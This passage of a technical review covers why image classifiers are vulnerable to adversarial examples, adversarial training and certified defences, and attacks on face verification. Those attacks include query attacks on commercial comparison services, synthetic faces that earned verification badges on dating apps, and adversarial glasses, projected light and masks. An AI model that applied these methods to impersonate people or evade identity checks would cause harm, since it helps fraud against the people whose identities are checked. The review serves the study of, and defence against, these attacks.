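In an earlier method, described in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), Fort, Cubuk and colleagues started from a training image of another class instead of noise, and changed it only within a random flat slice of the 3,072-dimensional image space. They looked for the smallest slice in which they could usually find an image that the network assigned to the target class with 50% probability. If slices of 50 dimensions are enough, the region has about 3,072 − 50 = 3,022 dimensions. In a well-trained ResNet20, the region for every CIFAR-10 class had more than 3,000 dimensions, so the class regions are very large by this measure too.

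But Fort and colleagues found the opposite relation with robustness. Networks with higher-dimensional regions coped better with random noise and ordinary image corruption, and wider networks and larger training sets also produced higher-dimensional regions. Fort and Ganguli worked on both studies. Both results can be true, because resistance to corruption differs from resistance to attack, and a slice measures how easily one can reach a region rather than how evenly samples spread within it. Still, "dimension" doesn't name a single property that always falls as networks improve.

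### What the newer accounts add to the older ones

Superposition is compatible with the older explanations. It gives a reason why a network's response to one feature should depend on many unrelated inputs, which is an unexplained assumption in the linear account. It could also explain the results of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, as Gorton and Lewis propose, but they did not run the experiment to test this.

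Salvatore and colleagues object that the linear account does not easily explain why many small steps work better than one large one, and that reliance on non-robust features would not explain why robust training compresses the whole class region. Their account overlaps most with the geometric one. A class region that extends freely in thousands of directions in which natural images hardly vary is much like Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary on a larger scale. However, training can change the region a network assigns to a class, but not the dimension of image space or of the data, which the earlier proofs of inevitability used. If the region's size causes the errors, a better training method could therefore reduce them.

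## What training, architecture and human vision reveal about the cause

The explanations lead to different predictions about what should make networks less fragile and whether perturbations should also mislead people. The table lists these predictions and includes convolution as another possible cause. Researchers stated some of the predictions, and the rest are inferred from their arguments.

| Proposed cause | More training data | Robust training | Other architectures | Human viewers |
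|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear response to many inputs | Little effect alone | Helps if the network can become less linear | Fragile if nearly linear | No clear prediction |
| Boundary tilted by overfitting | Helps | Helps by removing the tilt | Fragile if they overfit | Not misled |
| Useful patterns people miss | Little effect alone | Helps, but lowers ordinary accuracy | Fragile on the same data | Misled mainly by attacks on robust networks |
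| Overlapping features | Little effect alone | Helps, but lowers ordinary accuracy | Fragile if features outnumber units | No clear prediction |
| Oversized class regions | Helps only if regions shrink | Helps by shrinking regions | Fragile if regions are large | Disagree with networks until regions shrink |
| Convolution | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Less fragile without it | No clear prediction |

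### Adversarial training and its need for data

More training images alone do not remove the fragility. CLIP learned from a massive collection of captioned images, yet Salvatore and colleagues note that it is still vulnerable to adversarial examples. This counts against overfitting to a small training set as the main cause.

More data does help when the training is adversarial. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small even after the worst perturbation of each image:

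min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

The expression inside the brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the worst δ. For each batch of images, the trainer approximates this δ by running an attack, usually about ten steps of PGD, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The trainer has to run a new attack for the next batch because the old perturbations are out of date once the weights change. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

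In the earlier two-pixel example, the classifiers x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ both give the image (1, 0) a score of 1, so ordinary accuracy does not distinguish between them. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, the first score can fall to 0.9, but the second can fall by 0.1 × 11 = 1.1, to −0.1, which changes the label. Adversarial training therefore favours the first classifier. It removes the tilt by penalising a large sum of absolute weights, so the example fits both the linear account and the tilted-boundary account.

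In late 2020, RobustBench listed two networks from the same month with the same design, one trained with extra data and one without. On CIFAR-10, the network with extra data had higher robust accuracy at 8/255 (65.87% against 57.14%) and higher accuracy on unaltered images (91.10% against 85.29%).

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far this improvement might go. They trained convolutional networks of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. For a hypothetical generator that produces perfect CIFAR-10 images, their formula for the loss is

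A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become.

The best way to use extra computing power depends on the quality of the synthetic images. With the poorest generator, a hundredfold increase in computing power is best used to train a network about 29 times as large on 3.5 times as many images. With one of the best generators, it is best used to train a network about 13 times as large on about 7 times as many images, because the network learns more from each additional image.

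The best network in the study reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% ordinary accuracy after training on 300 million different synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in CIFAR-10's training set. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy, slightly more than the previous record-holder of a similar kind, which had 267 million weights and the same training budget. Some of the earlier difficulty therefore came from training networks that were too large on too few images.

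According to the fitted formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors of the time. This is hundreds of millions of times the computation they used for their best network. Because the extrapolation is so long, it is uncertain, and the exact ceiling is less certain than the finding that gains slow well before it.

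### The best results and what they cost

Progress on the main benchmarks has been slow since then. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 robust networks on RobustBench and found that the newest dated from 2024. The table gives the most robust network on each benchmark as of July 2026 and the average loss of ordinary accuracy across all the robust networks listed for that benchmark. Bunzel measured this loss against ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

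| Benchmark and L-infinity budget | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of that network | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.52 points |

The limit on how much an attacker may alter each image is half as large for ImageNet, so its figure cannot be compared directly with the others. Even on CIFAR-10, an attacker can make the best network mislabel about a quarter of the test images, including those it mislabels without an attack.

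The average losses are approximate. For about half of the networks, Bunzel had no published accuracy for an ordinary version of the same architecture and used that of a related architecture instead. Keeping only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 loss to 13.96 points but hardly changes the others. The robust networks also sometimes had extra training data that the ordinary ones lacked, which would make the accuracy lost to robustness look smaller than it is.

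If robust training makes a network give up useful but fragile patterns, its accuracy should fall. Gorton and Lewis also expect a loss, but because a network can represent fewer features if it has to reduce superposition to become robust. They therefore consider some trade-off between robustness and accuracy unavoidable. The larger loss on CIFAR-100, where the network has to separate a hundred classes instead of ten, fits both explanations.

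However, networks trained on extra data in the 2020 comparison were more accurate on both attacked and unaltered images. Part of the loss in accuracy must therefore come from having too little data for a harder task, so the loss measured at any one time is a poor guide to how much accuracy a network would have to give up with unlimited data.

### Networks without convolution

Vision transformers let researchers test whether convolution is the cause. A transformer cuts the image into small squares and repeatedly combines information from them. The content of the squares determines how much each one contributes, whereas the weights of a convolutional filter are fixed.

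Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compare two networks of each type in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. All four were adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255 with three steps of PGD. The accuracies below are for the same 1,000 ImageNet images, with robustness tested using AutoAttack.

| Network | Type | Weights | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
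| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The fairest comparison is between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which are almost the same size and had similar training. They differ by 2.2 percentage points, or 22 images, which could easily be chance. The two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-L and ResNet-101, differ by 17.9 points. ResNet-101 was much smaller and had a shorter training schedule, so size and training seem to matter far more than whether a network uses convolution.

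Undefended transformers are fragile too. Salvatore and colleagues found very large class regions in a version of CLIP that uses a vision transformer to process images. On RobustBench, a convolutional network leads on CIFAR-10 and a Swin transformer leads on ImageNet.

Convolution is therefore not necessary for adversarial examples, and removing it does not produce a robust network. Convolution may still influence which perturbations work best, as Tsuzuku and Sato's wave patterns suggest. The comparison of ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L includes only one trained copy of each network, so it can't rule out a small effect of convolution on robustness.

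### When perturbations mislead people

Bartoldson and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which perturbations affected human viewers. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues found that perturbations computed on ordinary networks could mislead people, but only when viewers had limited time. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues misled people with small L2 perturbations of ImageNet photographs, more easily when they computed them on a robust network. More time did not necessarily help those viewers find the right category.

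This difference supports the view that ordinary networks rely on patterns people miss. If robust training forces a network to use the patterns people use, an attacker has to alter those patterns to fool it, and people may then see a different object. On this view, an attacker can fool an ordinary network more easily, by altering only the patterns people miss.

Bartoldson and colleagues saw the same effect on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, their best network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it had already mislabelled without the attack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these images and then the originals. On average, they were right on about 64% of the attacked images, roughly 25% below their accuracy on the originals, and each did at least 21% worse.

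The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted the image. They kept an image as valid if one person recognised the labelled object with high confidence, or if at least two of four viewers (three people and GPT-4) gave the right label. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In the rest, the object was usually just unclear.

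Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so some of the measured failures, though not most, are faults in the test. Assuming people would also correctly classify every image on which the network withstood the attack, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. This is close to the ceiling the scaling formula predicts, but it isn't a measure of human robust accuracy, because nobody computed perturbations to fool the three viewers. The match could also be a coincidence, since there were only three viewers, all from the research team.

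Reznik and colleagues asked whether robust networks and people also agree about images farther from ordinary photographs. They used BigGAN, an image-generating network, to search for pictures that one robust classifier confidently placed in one category and another classifier placed in a different one, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories with no time limit, making 10,080 judgments on 1,008 images.

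The four networks matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants predicted those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average across the four networks had to be 50%, because the two classifiers always disagreed about these images and each human choice matched exactly one of them. The result shows that none of the four was much closer to people than the others. Reznik and colleagues calculate that a network with human-like categories could have reached 85.5% to 87.9%.

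Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to create the images, give a better measure of the general gap between networks and people. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones because robust training constrains a network only close to its training images. A network can share some human sensitivities there and still have different category boundaries from humans elsewhere. This also fits Salvatore and colleagues' finding that even the most robust networks have class regions with far more dimensions than natural images.

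### Robustness that can be proved

A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the label of a particular image, whereas testing by attack leaves this uncertain. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a widely used method that adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

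Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the winning label has a probability p above one half. The label then cannot change under any perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. If σ is 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1, and the network labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat", then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and R is about 0.58.

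This formula assumes the worst case, which is a flat boundary. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the "cat" side, the original image is 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary. Moving the image that far toward the boundary puts half of the copies on the other side. With any other shape of boundary, the attacker needs at least as large a perturbation to bring the probability down to one half. In practice, p is an estimate from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

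A radius of 0.58 is small if an attacker can change every pixel. On a CIFAR-10 image, it guarantees that the label stays the same when every value changes by up to 0.58/√3,072, or about 2.7 levels out of 255. On a 224-pixel colour image, the same radius allows changes of only 0.4 of a level. Adding more noise increases σ but also hides more of the image, which tends to lower p and ordinary accuracy.

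Here too, the noise is much larger than the attacks the classifier is certified to resist. With σ = 0.25, the noise typically has an L2 norm of about 14 on a CIFAR-10 image, 24 times the certified radius.

Patches need a different certificate, because they can change pixels by any amount. One approach classifies many narrow vertical bands of the image separately and counts their votes. Suppose an image is 32 pixels wide, and a band 4 pixels wide starts at each column, wrapping around at the edge. A patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 bands. If "stop sign" wins by 26 votes to 6, the patch can switch at most 8 votes to the other label, and "stop sign" still wins by 18 to 14. This holds wherever the patch is and whatever it shows. However, each vote uses only an eighth of the image, so mistakes on unaltered images are more likely.

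All such guarantees cover only the type of change they assume. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work that changed an image's hue and saturation while preserving its brightness. These changes, which can far exceed the usual pixel limits, reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

### Defences that did not hold

Croce and Hein's tests showed that many defences proposed as improvements on adversarial training, or as alternatives that need less computation, offered little protection. Of the 45 defended networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in late 2020, four had robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, although they labelled at least 89% of unaltered images correctly.

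On that list, high accuracy on unaltered images was a warning sign of weak robustness. Six defences trained without extra data exceeded 90% on this measure, but none had a robust accuracy above 37%. The network from Mądry's group scored lower on unaltered images, at 87.14%, but had a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

New defences can also be tuned to a fixed test. *RobustBench*, the paper describing the ranking, therefore invites outside researchers to submit attacks designed for particular defences, especially where AutoAttack's results show signs that a score is inflated.

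Recent work also raises doubts about what to measure. Durgule recorded each step of the PGD attack and found that the loss rose in similar ways for networks with very different robust accuracies, so tracking how the loss rises cannot replace testing accuracy. Bunzel wants papers to report how much ordinary accuracy a defended network loses compared with an undefended one. Reznik and colleagues argue that evaluators should test agreement with people separately from robustness.

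### Telling the explanations apart

The evidence contradicts the idea that convolution is the cause, and the results for CLIP make overfitting to scarce data an unlikely general explanation. Almost every explanation predicted that adversarial training would help, so its success is weak evidence for any one of them over the others. The explanation that networks rely on patterns people miss has the best support from experiments with human viewers, because attacks on robust networks mislead people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks do. But robust networks still classify many images differently from people, so removing fragile patterns isn't enough to make a network categorize images as people do.

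The remaining explanations can all be partly true. A network might learn thousands of fragile patterns because they predict the label, store them in overlapping directions because it has too few units, and respond to them almost linearly. An attacker could then combine many tiny changes, and the region assigned to each class would be very large. Researchers do not yet know which of these properties a designer would have to change to make the network robust.

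Experiments with artificial images could help identify the cause, because the experimenter would know every pattern that predicts the label. One set of images would contain only patterns too large for the attacker to reverse, and a second set would add fragile ones. The experimenter would train networks of several widths on each set, without attacked images, and test them with AutoAttack. If the attack fooled only the networks trained on the second set, whatever their width, the data would be the main cause. If it also fooled networks trained on the first set, but not those with more units than patterns, superposition would be the better explanation.

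To test the class-region account, researchers need a way to shrink the regions directly. If they trained a network to have smaller regions, without using any attacked images, and it became robust, the size of the regions would look like a cause and not just a by-product of adversarial training. Researchers cannot run the same test for superposition in real networks until they have a method of changing it directly.

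## How a perturbed image file can defeat face verification

Networks that compare faces also have this weakness, whatever its cause. An attacker who can edit the image file a face network receives can alter it as freely as researchers do in laboratory tests, with no camera to blur the changes. The case for concern is strongest for this kind of attack, although most of the evidence comes from individual networks and comparison services, and only a little from complete products.

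### From a photograph to a match

Face verification checks whether two images show the same person, for example when someone unlocks a phone. Face identification searches a gallery of known faces for the person in one image. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) calls the first one-to-one recognition and the second one-to-many.

Both begin with the same steps. A detector finds the face and crops the image around it. An alignment step then rotates and scales the crop so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions. In one test that Kilany and Mahfouz cite, alignment raised the accuracy of a network called FaceNet from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two-thirds of its errors. The network turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that often has several hundred entries. The system compares two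 embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It accepts the two faces as the same person if the similarity reaches a match threshold, τ.

The operator chooses the threshold by comparing many pairs of photographs of different people and measuring the false match rate, which is the share of these pairs that the system wrongly accepts. With 10,000 pairs and a target of 1%, the operator sets the threshold so that the system accepts exactly 100 pairs. A lower false match rate needs a higher threshold, which also makes the system reject more genuine users. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025) gives thresholds for four networks at a rate of 1%. They range from 0.167 to 0.409, so a similarity of 0.3 is a match on some networks but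 not on others.

Strangers sometimes match without any attack. At a false match rate of 0.1%, someone who tries 30 unrelated faces has about a 3% chance of being accepted (1 − 0.999³⁰). *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) reports that "MasterFaces", images that each match unusually many people, beat this kind of baseline for 5 to 30 attempts against systems built on commercial comparison services. In identification, each person in the gallery adds another chance of a false match. With 1,000 people and the same rate, the chance of at least one false match is 63%, so identification needs a stricter threshold.

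### Dodging and impersonation

Write f for the network, x for the attacker's image and δ for the perturbation. In a dodging attack, the attacker wants the system not to match x with another photograph r of the same person, so the aim is to minimise

cos(f(x + δ), f(r)), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

until it falls below τ. In an impersonation attack, r shows somebody else, and the attacker maximises the same expression until it reaches τ.

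Neither attack needs class labels. A face network has to work for people who were not in its training data, so the system discards the list of names used in training and keeps only the embedding. The attacker needs one photograph, and perturbs the image so that its embedding moves towards or away from that photograph's embedding. FGSM and PGD work as before, except that they use the gradient of the similarity with respect to the pixels instead of the gradient of the loss.

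For example, suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that the similarity threshold is 0.3, an angle of 72.5°. Anna's enrolled photograph has the embedding (1, 0). A new photograph of her is at 50° to it, with the embedding (0.643, 0.766), so the similarity is 0.643 and the system accepts her. Ben's photograph is at 88°, with a similarity of 0.035, so the system rejects him. If a perturbation turns Ben's embedding 16° towards Anna's enrolled one, to (0.309, 0.951), the similarity rises to 0.309 and the system accepts him as Anna. Anna can dodge recognition with a perturbation that turns her new photograph's embedding 23° further away, to (0.292, 0.956), which lowers the similarity to 0.292.

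Impersonation is usually harder than dodging because far fewer embeddings will succeed. At a false match rate of 0.1%, only about one in every 1,000 strangers' faces is close enough to Anna's to count as an impersonation, while the rest are far enough away to count as a dodge. A perturbation that pushes an embedding in a partly wrong direction may therefore still be enough for dodging, but will seldom be enough for impersonation.

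An attacker with the network's weights knows which direction to turn the embedding, so the difficulty depends on how far it has to turn. In the example, Ben's embedding has to turn less than Anna's. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.5 (60°), Ben has to turn his by 28° and Anna has to turn hers by only 10°. A stricter threshold therefore makes impersonation harder but dodging easier.

### Attacks with full access

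Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, tested 15 ordinarily trained face networks on pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection. The networks judged 98.2% to 99.7% of unaltered pairs correctly. For each pair, the researchers looked for the smallest L-infinity budget at which an iterative attack much like PGD succeeded. Depending on the network, the median was 1.06 to 1.78 levels out of 255 for dodging and 0.77 to 1.41 for impersonation. People did poorly at spotting perturbations of one or two levels in the bird photographs, so few would notice these.

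Impersonation needed the smaller change on 14 of the 15 networks, although Yang and colleagues describe it as the harder attack in general. Their thresholds may explain this result. They chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the test pairs, which gave cosine similarities between 0.16 and 0.46. A system that has to keep impostors out would normally use a higher threshold.

The more accurate networks were not more robust. Adversarial training raised the median change needed to fool a network to about ten levels or more, but the best of the six networks trained this way judged only 91.3% of unaltered pairs correctly. Guessing would score 50%, since half of the pairs show the same person. An error rate near 9% is far too high for a payment or a border check.

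### Attacks without the weights

An attacker rarely has the weights of a commercial service. Yang and colleagues used each of their 15 networks as a substitute, with a budget of eight levels, and found that perturbations transferred well between networks with similar designs or training, but poorly from FaceNet, which differs from the others in both. Different face networks also seem to rely on different parts of the face, which may make transfer harder than between ordinary image classifiers.

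Attacks computed on one network can transfer very poorly to commercial services. *SAP-DIFF* (2025) reports that adversarial patches computed on FaceNet alone succeeded in 3.5% of cases on Face++, 6% on iFLYTEK and 0% on Aliyun. Computing them on several networks together raised the success rate, mainly on Face++.

The other route is to query the target. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the attacker learns only whether two faces match. The search starts with an image that already produces the result the attacker wants, then gradually makes it look more like the original. Every reported image is therefore a success, and the paper measures how much each one still differs from the original. For impersonation on the ArcFace network, the average remaining error over 500 pairs was equivalent to changing every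 pixel value by about 12 levels after 1,000 queries, 1.6 after 10,000 and 0.9 after 100,000.

In these verification tests, impersonation again needed slightly smaller changes than dodging. In identification with a gallery of 500 people, dodging needed smaller changes than impersonation. An attacker can dodge identification by resembling anyone else in the gallery, but to impersonate a chosen person, the attacker has to resemble that person more than all the others.

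Dong and colleagues also attacked a face comparison service run by Tencent, using ten pairs of faces and up to 10,000 queries for each pair. The attack worked, but the average error was equivalent to about 13 levels, eight times as much as on ArcFace with the same number of queries. Changes of that size are easier to notice, and ten pairs is a small sample.

More recent work needs far fewer queries for each target because it no longer keeps the perturbation small. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, created synthetic faces that look unlike the target but still match it. They tested these faces on Amazon's CompareFaces service, which has a default threshold of 0.80. Amazon recommends a stricter threshold of 0.99 for law enforcement. The table gives the success rates for faces with a chosen characteristic, with no queries to Amazon's service and with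 100.

| Characteristic of the synthetic face | No queries, threshold 0.80 | No queries, threshold 0.99 | 100 queries, threshold 0.80 | 100 queries, threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 23.8% | 1.2% | 94.2% | 14.6% |
| Female | 33.2% | 1.6% | 92.0% | 8.6% |
| White | 62.8% | 6.6% | 98.2% | 41.0% |
| Black | 22.2% | 1.4% | 99.2% | 40.8% |
| Asian | 35.6% | 1.8% | 98.8% | 24.6% |

The figure of 100 queries excludes the scores the attacker must first get from the service for comparisons among their own 100 reference images. There are up to 10,000 of these comparisons, but the attacker can reuse the scores for every target. None of the 100 queries about a target depends on the answer to another, so a defence designed to detect gradual changes to one image would probably miss them.

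Kim and colleagues explain their results geometrically, conjecturing that faces with a shared characteristic fill a k-dimensional range of directions in the d-dimensional embedding space. The average squared cosine between a random embedding and the nearest direction in that range is k/d. If k is 100 and d is 512, the typical similarity is √(100/512), or 0.44. Many face networks accept any face within 70° of the target, a similarity of 0.34, so most targets should have a matching face of almost any chosen kind. This resembles the oversized class regions that Salvatore and colleagues describe, since the system matches faces that nobody would confuse.

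One defence is therefore a higher threshold. Raising it on an existing network rejects too many genuine users, but Kim and colleagues trained a prototype for a higher threshold from the start, and the attack's success rate fell by more than 80%. Returning only "accept" or "reject", or adding noise to the scores, would also give the attacker less information.

### Where a system accepts files

Some remote identity checks require the customer to upload a picture of a passport or driving licence, which software then compares with a selfie. Applicants for some identity documents can also submit a digital portrait. In both cases, an attacker may be able to alter the reference image and leave the live one unchanged.

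Kim and colleagues showed that this can work on real products. They uploaded synthetic profile pictures to the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder, then completed the live face check with their own faces. The accounts received verification badges, even though the person in the picture and the person at the camera could even differ in gender. On Tinder the attack was only partly effective. The attack tested whole verification systems, not just networks, but it doesn't show that a bank's checks would fail in the same way, because banks have more reason than dating apps to turn away doubtful customers.

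### Compression, resizing and cropping

A service has to crop and resize the face in an uploaded image before the network can use it, and it may also compress the image. JPEG compression rounds off fine detail, which can remove part of a perturbation. In tests by Yang and colleagues, compression raised the median change needed under the iterative attack to 2.77 levels for dodging and 2.23 for impersonation, above the range for undefended networks. But JPEG is a weak defence against a careful attacker, because under a slower attack that minimises the L2 norm, the changes needed were no larger than for some networks without compression.

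Resizing would remove most random noise. Shrinking an image by a factor of nine in each direction averages 81 pixels into one, so random changes of eight levels up or down mostly cancel, leaving a change of less than one level. If the attacker takes the resizing into account and changes all 81 pixels in the same direction, the full eight levels remain.

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, measured how resizing and cropping affect dodging attacks. They used 3,000 photographs of 300 people and the same ArcFace network throughout. Using a different face detector from the one the attacker had assumed mattered much more than using a different resizing method, which made little difference. With one attack, LowKey, the average similarity between an original photograph and its perturbed copy was −0.58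 when the detectors matched and 0.56 with one other detector. In the worst detector pairings, the success rate fell from 100% to 22%, though in many others it stayed above 90%.

Different detectors crop the image differently, so the perturbation ends up in a different position in the network's input. The perturbation can also move the crop. When Croft and colleagues ran the original detector again on the perturbed images, the crop shifted slightly and LowKey's average similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30. An attacker can prepare for this by computing the perturbation for several detectors and resizing methods at once. This raised LowKey's success rate from 66% to 90% against the detector on which it had been least successful.

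### Perturbations that protect photographs

The same technique can protect people from unwanted recognition. Someone who posts photographs online can perturb them first, so that a company collecting images cannot match them with other pictures of the same person. LowKey was designed for this, as was TIP-IM, another attack that Croft and colleagues tested. The drop in success caused by a different detector leaves these users less protected, and they cannot know which detector a company will use.

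Many newer tools redraw the face with an image generator instead of keeping their changes within a small limit. They try to make the photograph match a chosen other person, called the decoy. *Adv-CPG* (2025) reports that its images' similarity to the decoy averages about 77.5 out of 100 on Face++ and 63.0 on Aliyun. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* reports about 72 and 55, and *Flux-Guard* (2026) also reports high averages on both services. These averages do not show how many photographs passed a service's match threshold.

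A photograph that matches the decoy may still match its owner. If the owner's and the decoy's embeddings are at right angles, an embedding halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to both, well above all the network thresholds given earlier. Privacy therefore depends on dodging (no longer matching the owner) more than on impersonation (matching the decoy). *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) measures the two separately and proposes a method that makes dodging more successful without losing the impersonation.

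Protection also has to last. Once someone has copied a photograph, its owner can't update the perturbation in that copy, but the company holding it can try newer networks on it or compare it with older pictures that the owner never protected. Altering files also does nothing when somebody else takes the photograph. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Adversarial Camouflage* and test patterns painted on the face instead.

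## Whether attacks on face verification work through a live camera

An attacker in front of a camera controls the scene but not the image file, so a perturbation has to be on a real face and still work after the camera records it. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues first edited face images digitally, and every attempt to dodge recognition or impersonate someone succeeded with an average change of 1.7 levels out of 255. Printing a perturbation and scanning it back in produced an average error of 22.9 levels, so they concluded that such a subtle change would probably fail even if someone could put it on a face.

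The effect of the errors depends on their size and on whether they are independent from pixel to pixel. Independent errors would mostly cancel, as random noise does. In the linear account's sum over 150,528 equally weighted values, a change of 1.7 levels in the best direction moves the score more than ten times as far as independent errors of this size. But many physical errors affect the whole pattern in the same way. Printers cannot produce some colours, blur removes fine detail, and a turned head moves the pattern to different pixels, where an image-specific perturbation may no longer work.

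Attackers who face a live camera use visible glasses, patches, masks or projected light instead of nearly imperceptible changes. These visible methods alter part of the face as strongly as necessary. A border officer may notice them, but nobody is watching when someone unlocks a phone or uses an unattended door. In those cases, the threat depends on whether the pattern also gets past the liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera.

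### Glasses, light and masks

Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on glasses frames that covered about 6.5% of the face image. They optimised each pattern over many photographs of the wearer at once so that it would work in varying conditions. They also penalised sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, which cameras record poorly, and colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. They attacked two networks whose weights they knew, one trained to recognise ten people and the other 143. Both groups included the three wearers. Dodging worked in 80% to 100% of the images, though one wearer needed larger frames to dodge the ten-person network. Impersonation was less reliable. The last column of the table counts only images for which the network's probability for the target also passed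 a threshold.

| People the network recognises | Wearer | Target | Labelled as target | Labelled as target, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | B | Wearer C | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | C | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | A | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | C | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

A verification system always has a threshold, so the last column is more relevant. With only six combinations of wearer and target, the spread from 0% to 100% matters more than any average. That spread means an attacker can't count on impersonating a particular person.

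Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, later reported glasses that were more robust and less conspicuous. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) lists many later designs, including ordinary decorative stickers, and patches whose position and pattern the attacker optimises together.

Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, used projected light patterns instead of a printed object. They tested 50 people in a room with fixed lighting. Of the 25 who tried to pass as the actor Rowan Atkinson, 23 succeeded against FaceNet and 21 against SphereFace, two networks whose weights the researchers knew. Against a commercial system, 15 of the 25 succeeded with patterns computed on FaceNet. Of the ten people who tried to avoid being recognized, all succeeded against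 FaceNet and SphereFace, and seven succeeded against the commercial system.

The threshold was fairly strict, with a false match rate of 0.01%, but the measure of success was generous, because an impersonation counted if any image captured over about 30 seconds passed. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, since at that rate the chance of any false match among 300 unrelated faces is only about 3%. The practical limits are more serious. Attempts failed when strong room light made the projection too faint, or when the pattern covered so much of the face that the system no longer detected a face. The attacker also has to know the lighting in advance and have a projector aimed at their own face.

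Flat patterns fit a curved face badly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, computed the shape as well as the colour of a partial mask. They searched over 224 numbers that describe a realistic face instead of moving thousands of surface points separately, which made the attack work better on models it was not computed on. In digital tests, the masks fooled a commercial face comparison service for 87% of pairs, compared with 36.25% for the better of two flat patches. All the patterns covered the eyes and nose and were computed on ArcFace, a face recognition model.

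Some of this success may come from the mask looking like the victim, as an ordinary disguise would, and not only from its adversarial pattern. Searches that began with the victim's features succeeded for 84.75% of pairs on a commercial service, compared with 45.25% for searches that began with random noise.

Yang and colleagues then had volunteers wear printed masks for 50 attacker-victim pairs. On three commercial services, the average similarity to the victim rose from below 25 out of 100 to between 75 and 84. These averages don't show how many pairs passed each service's threshold, but a rise of more than 50 points is far too large to be an accident of lighting or pose.

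### Recent work on dodging

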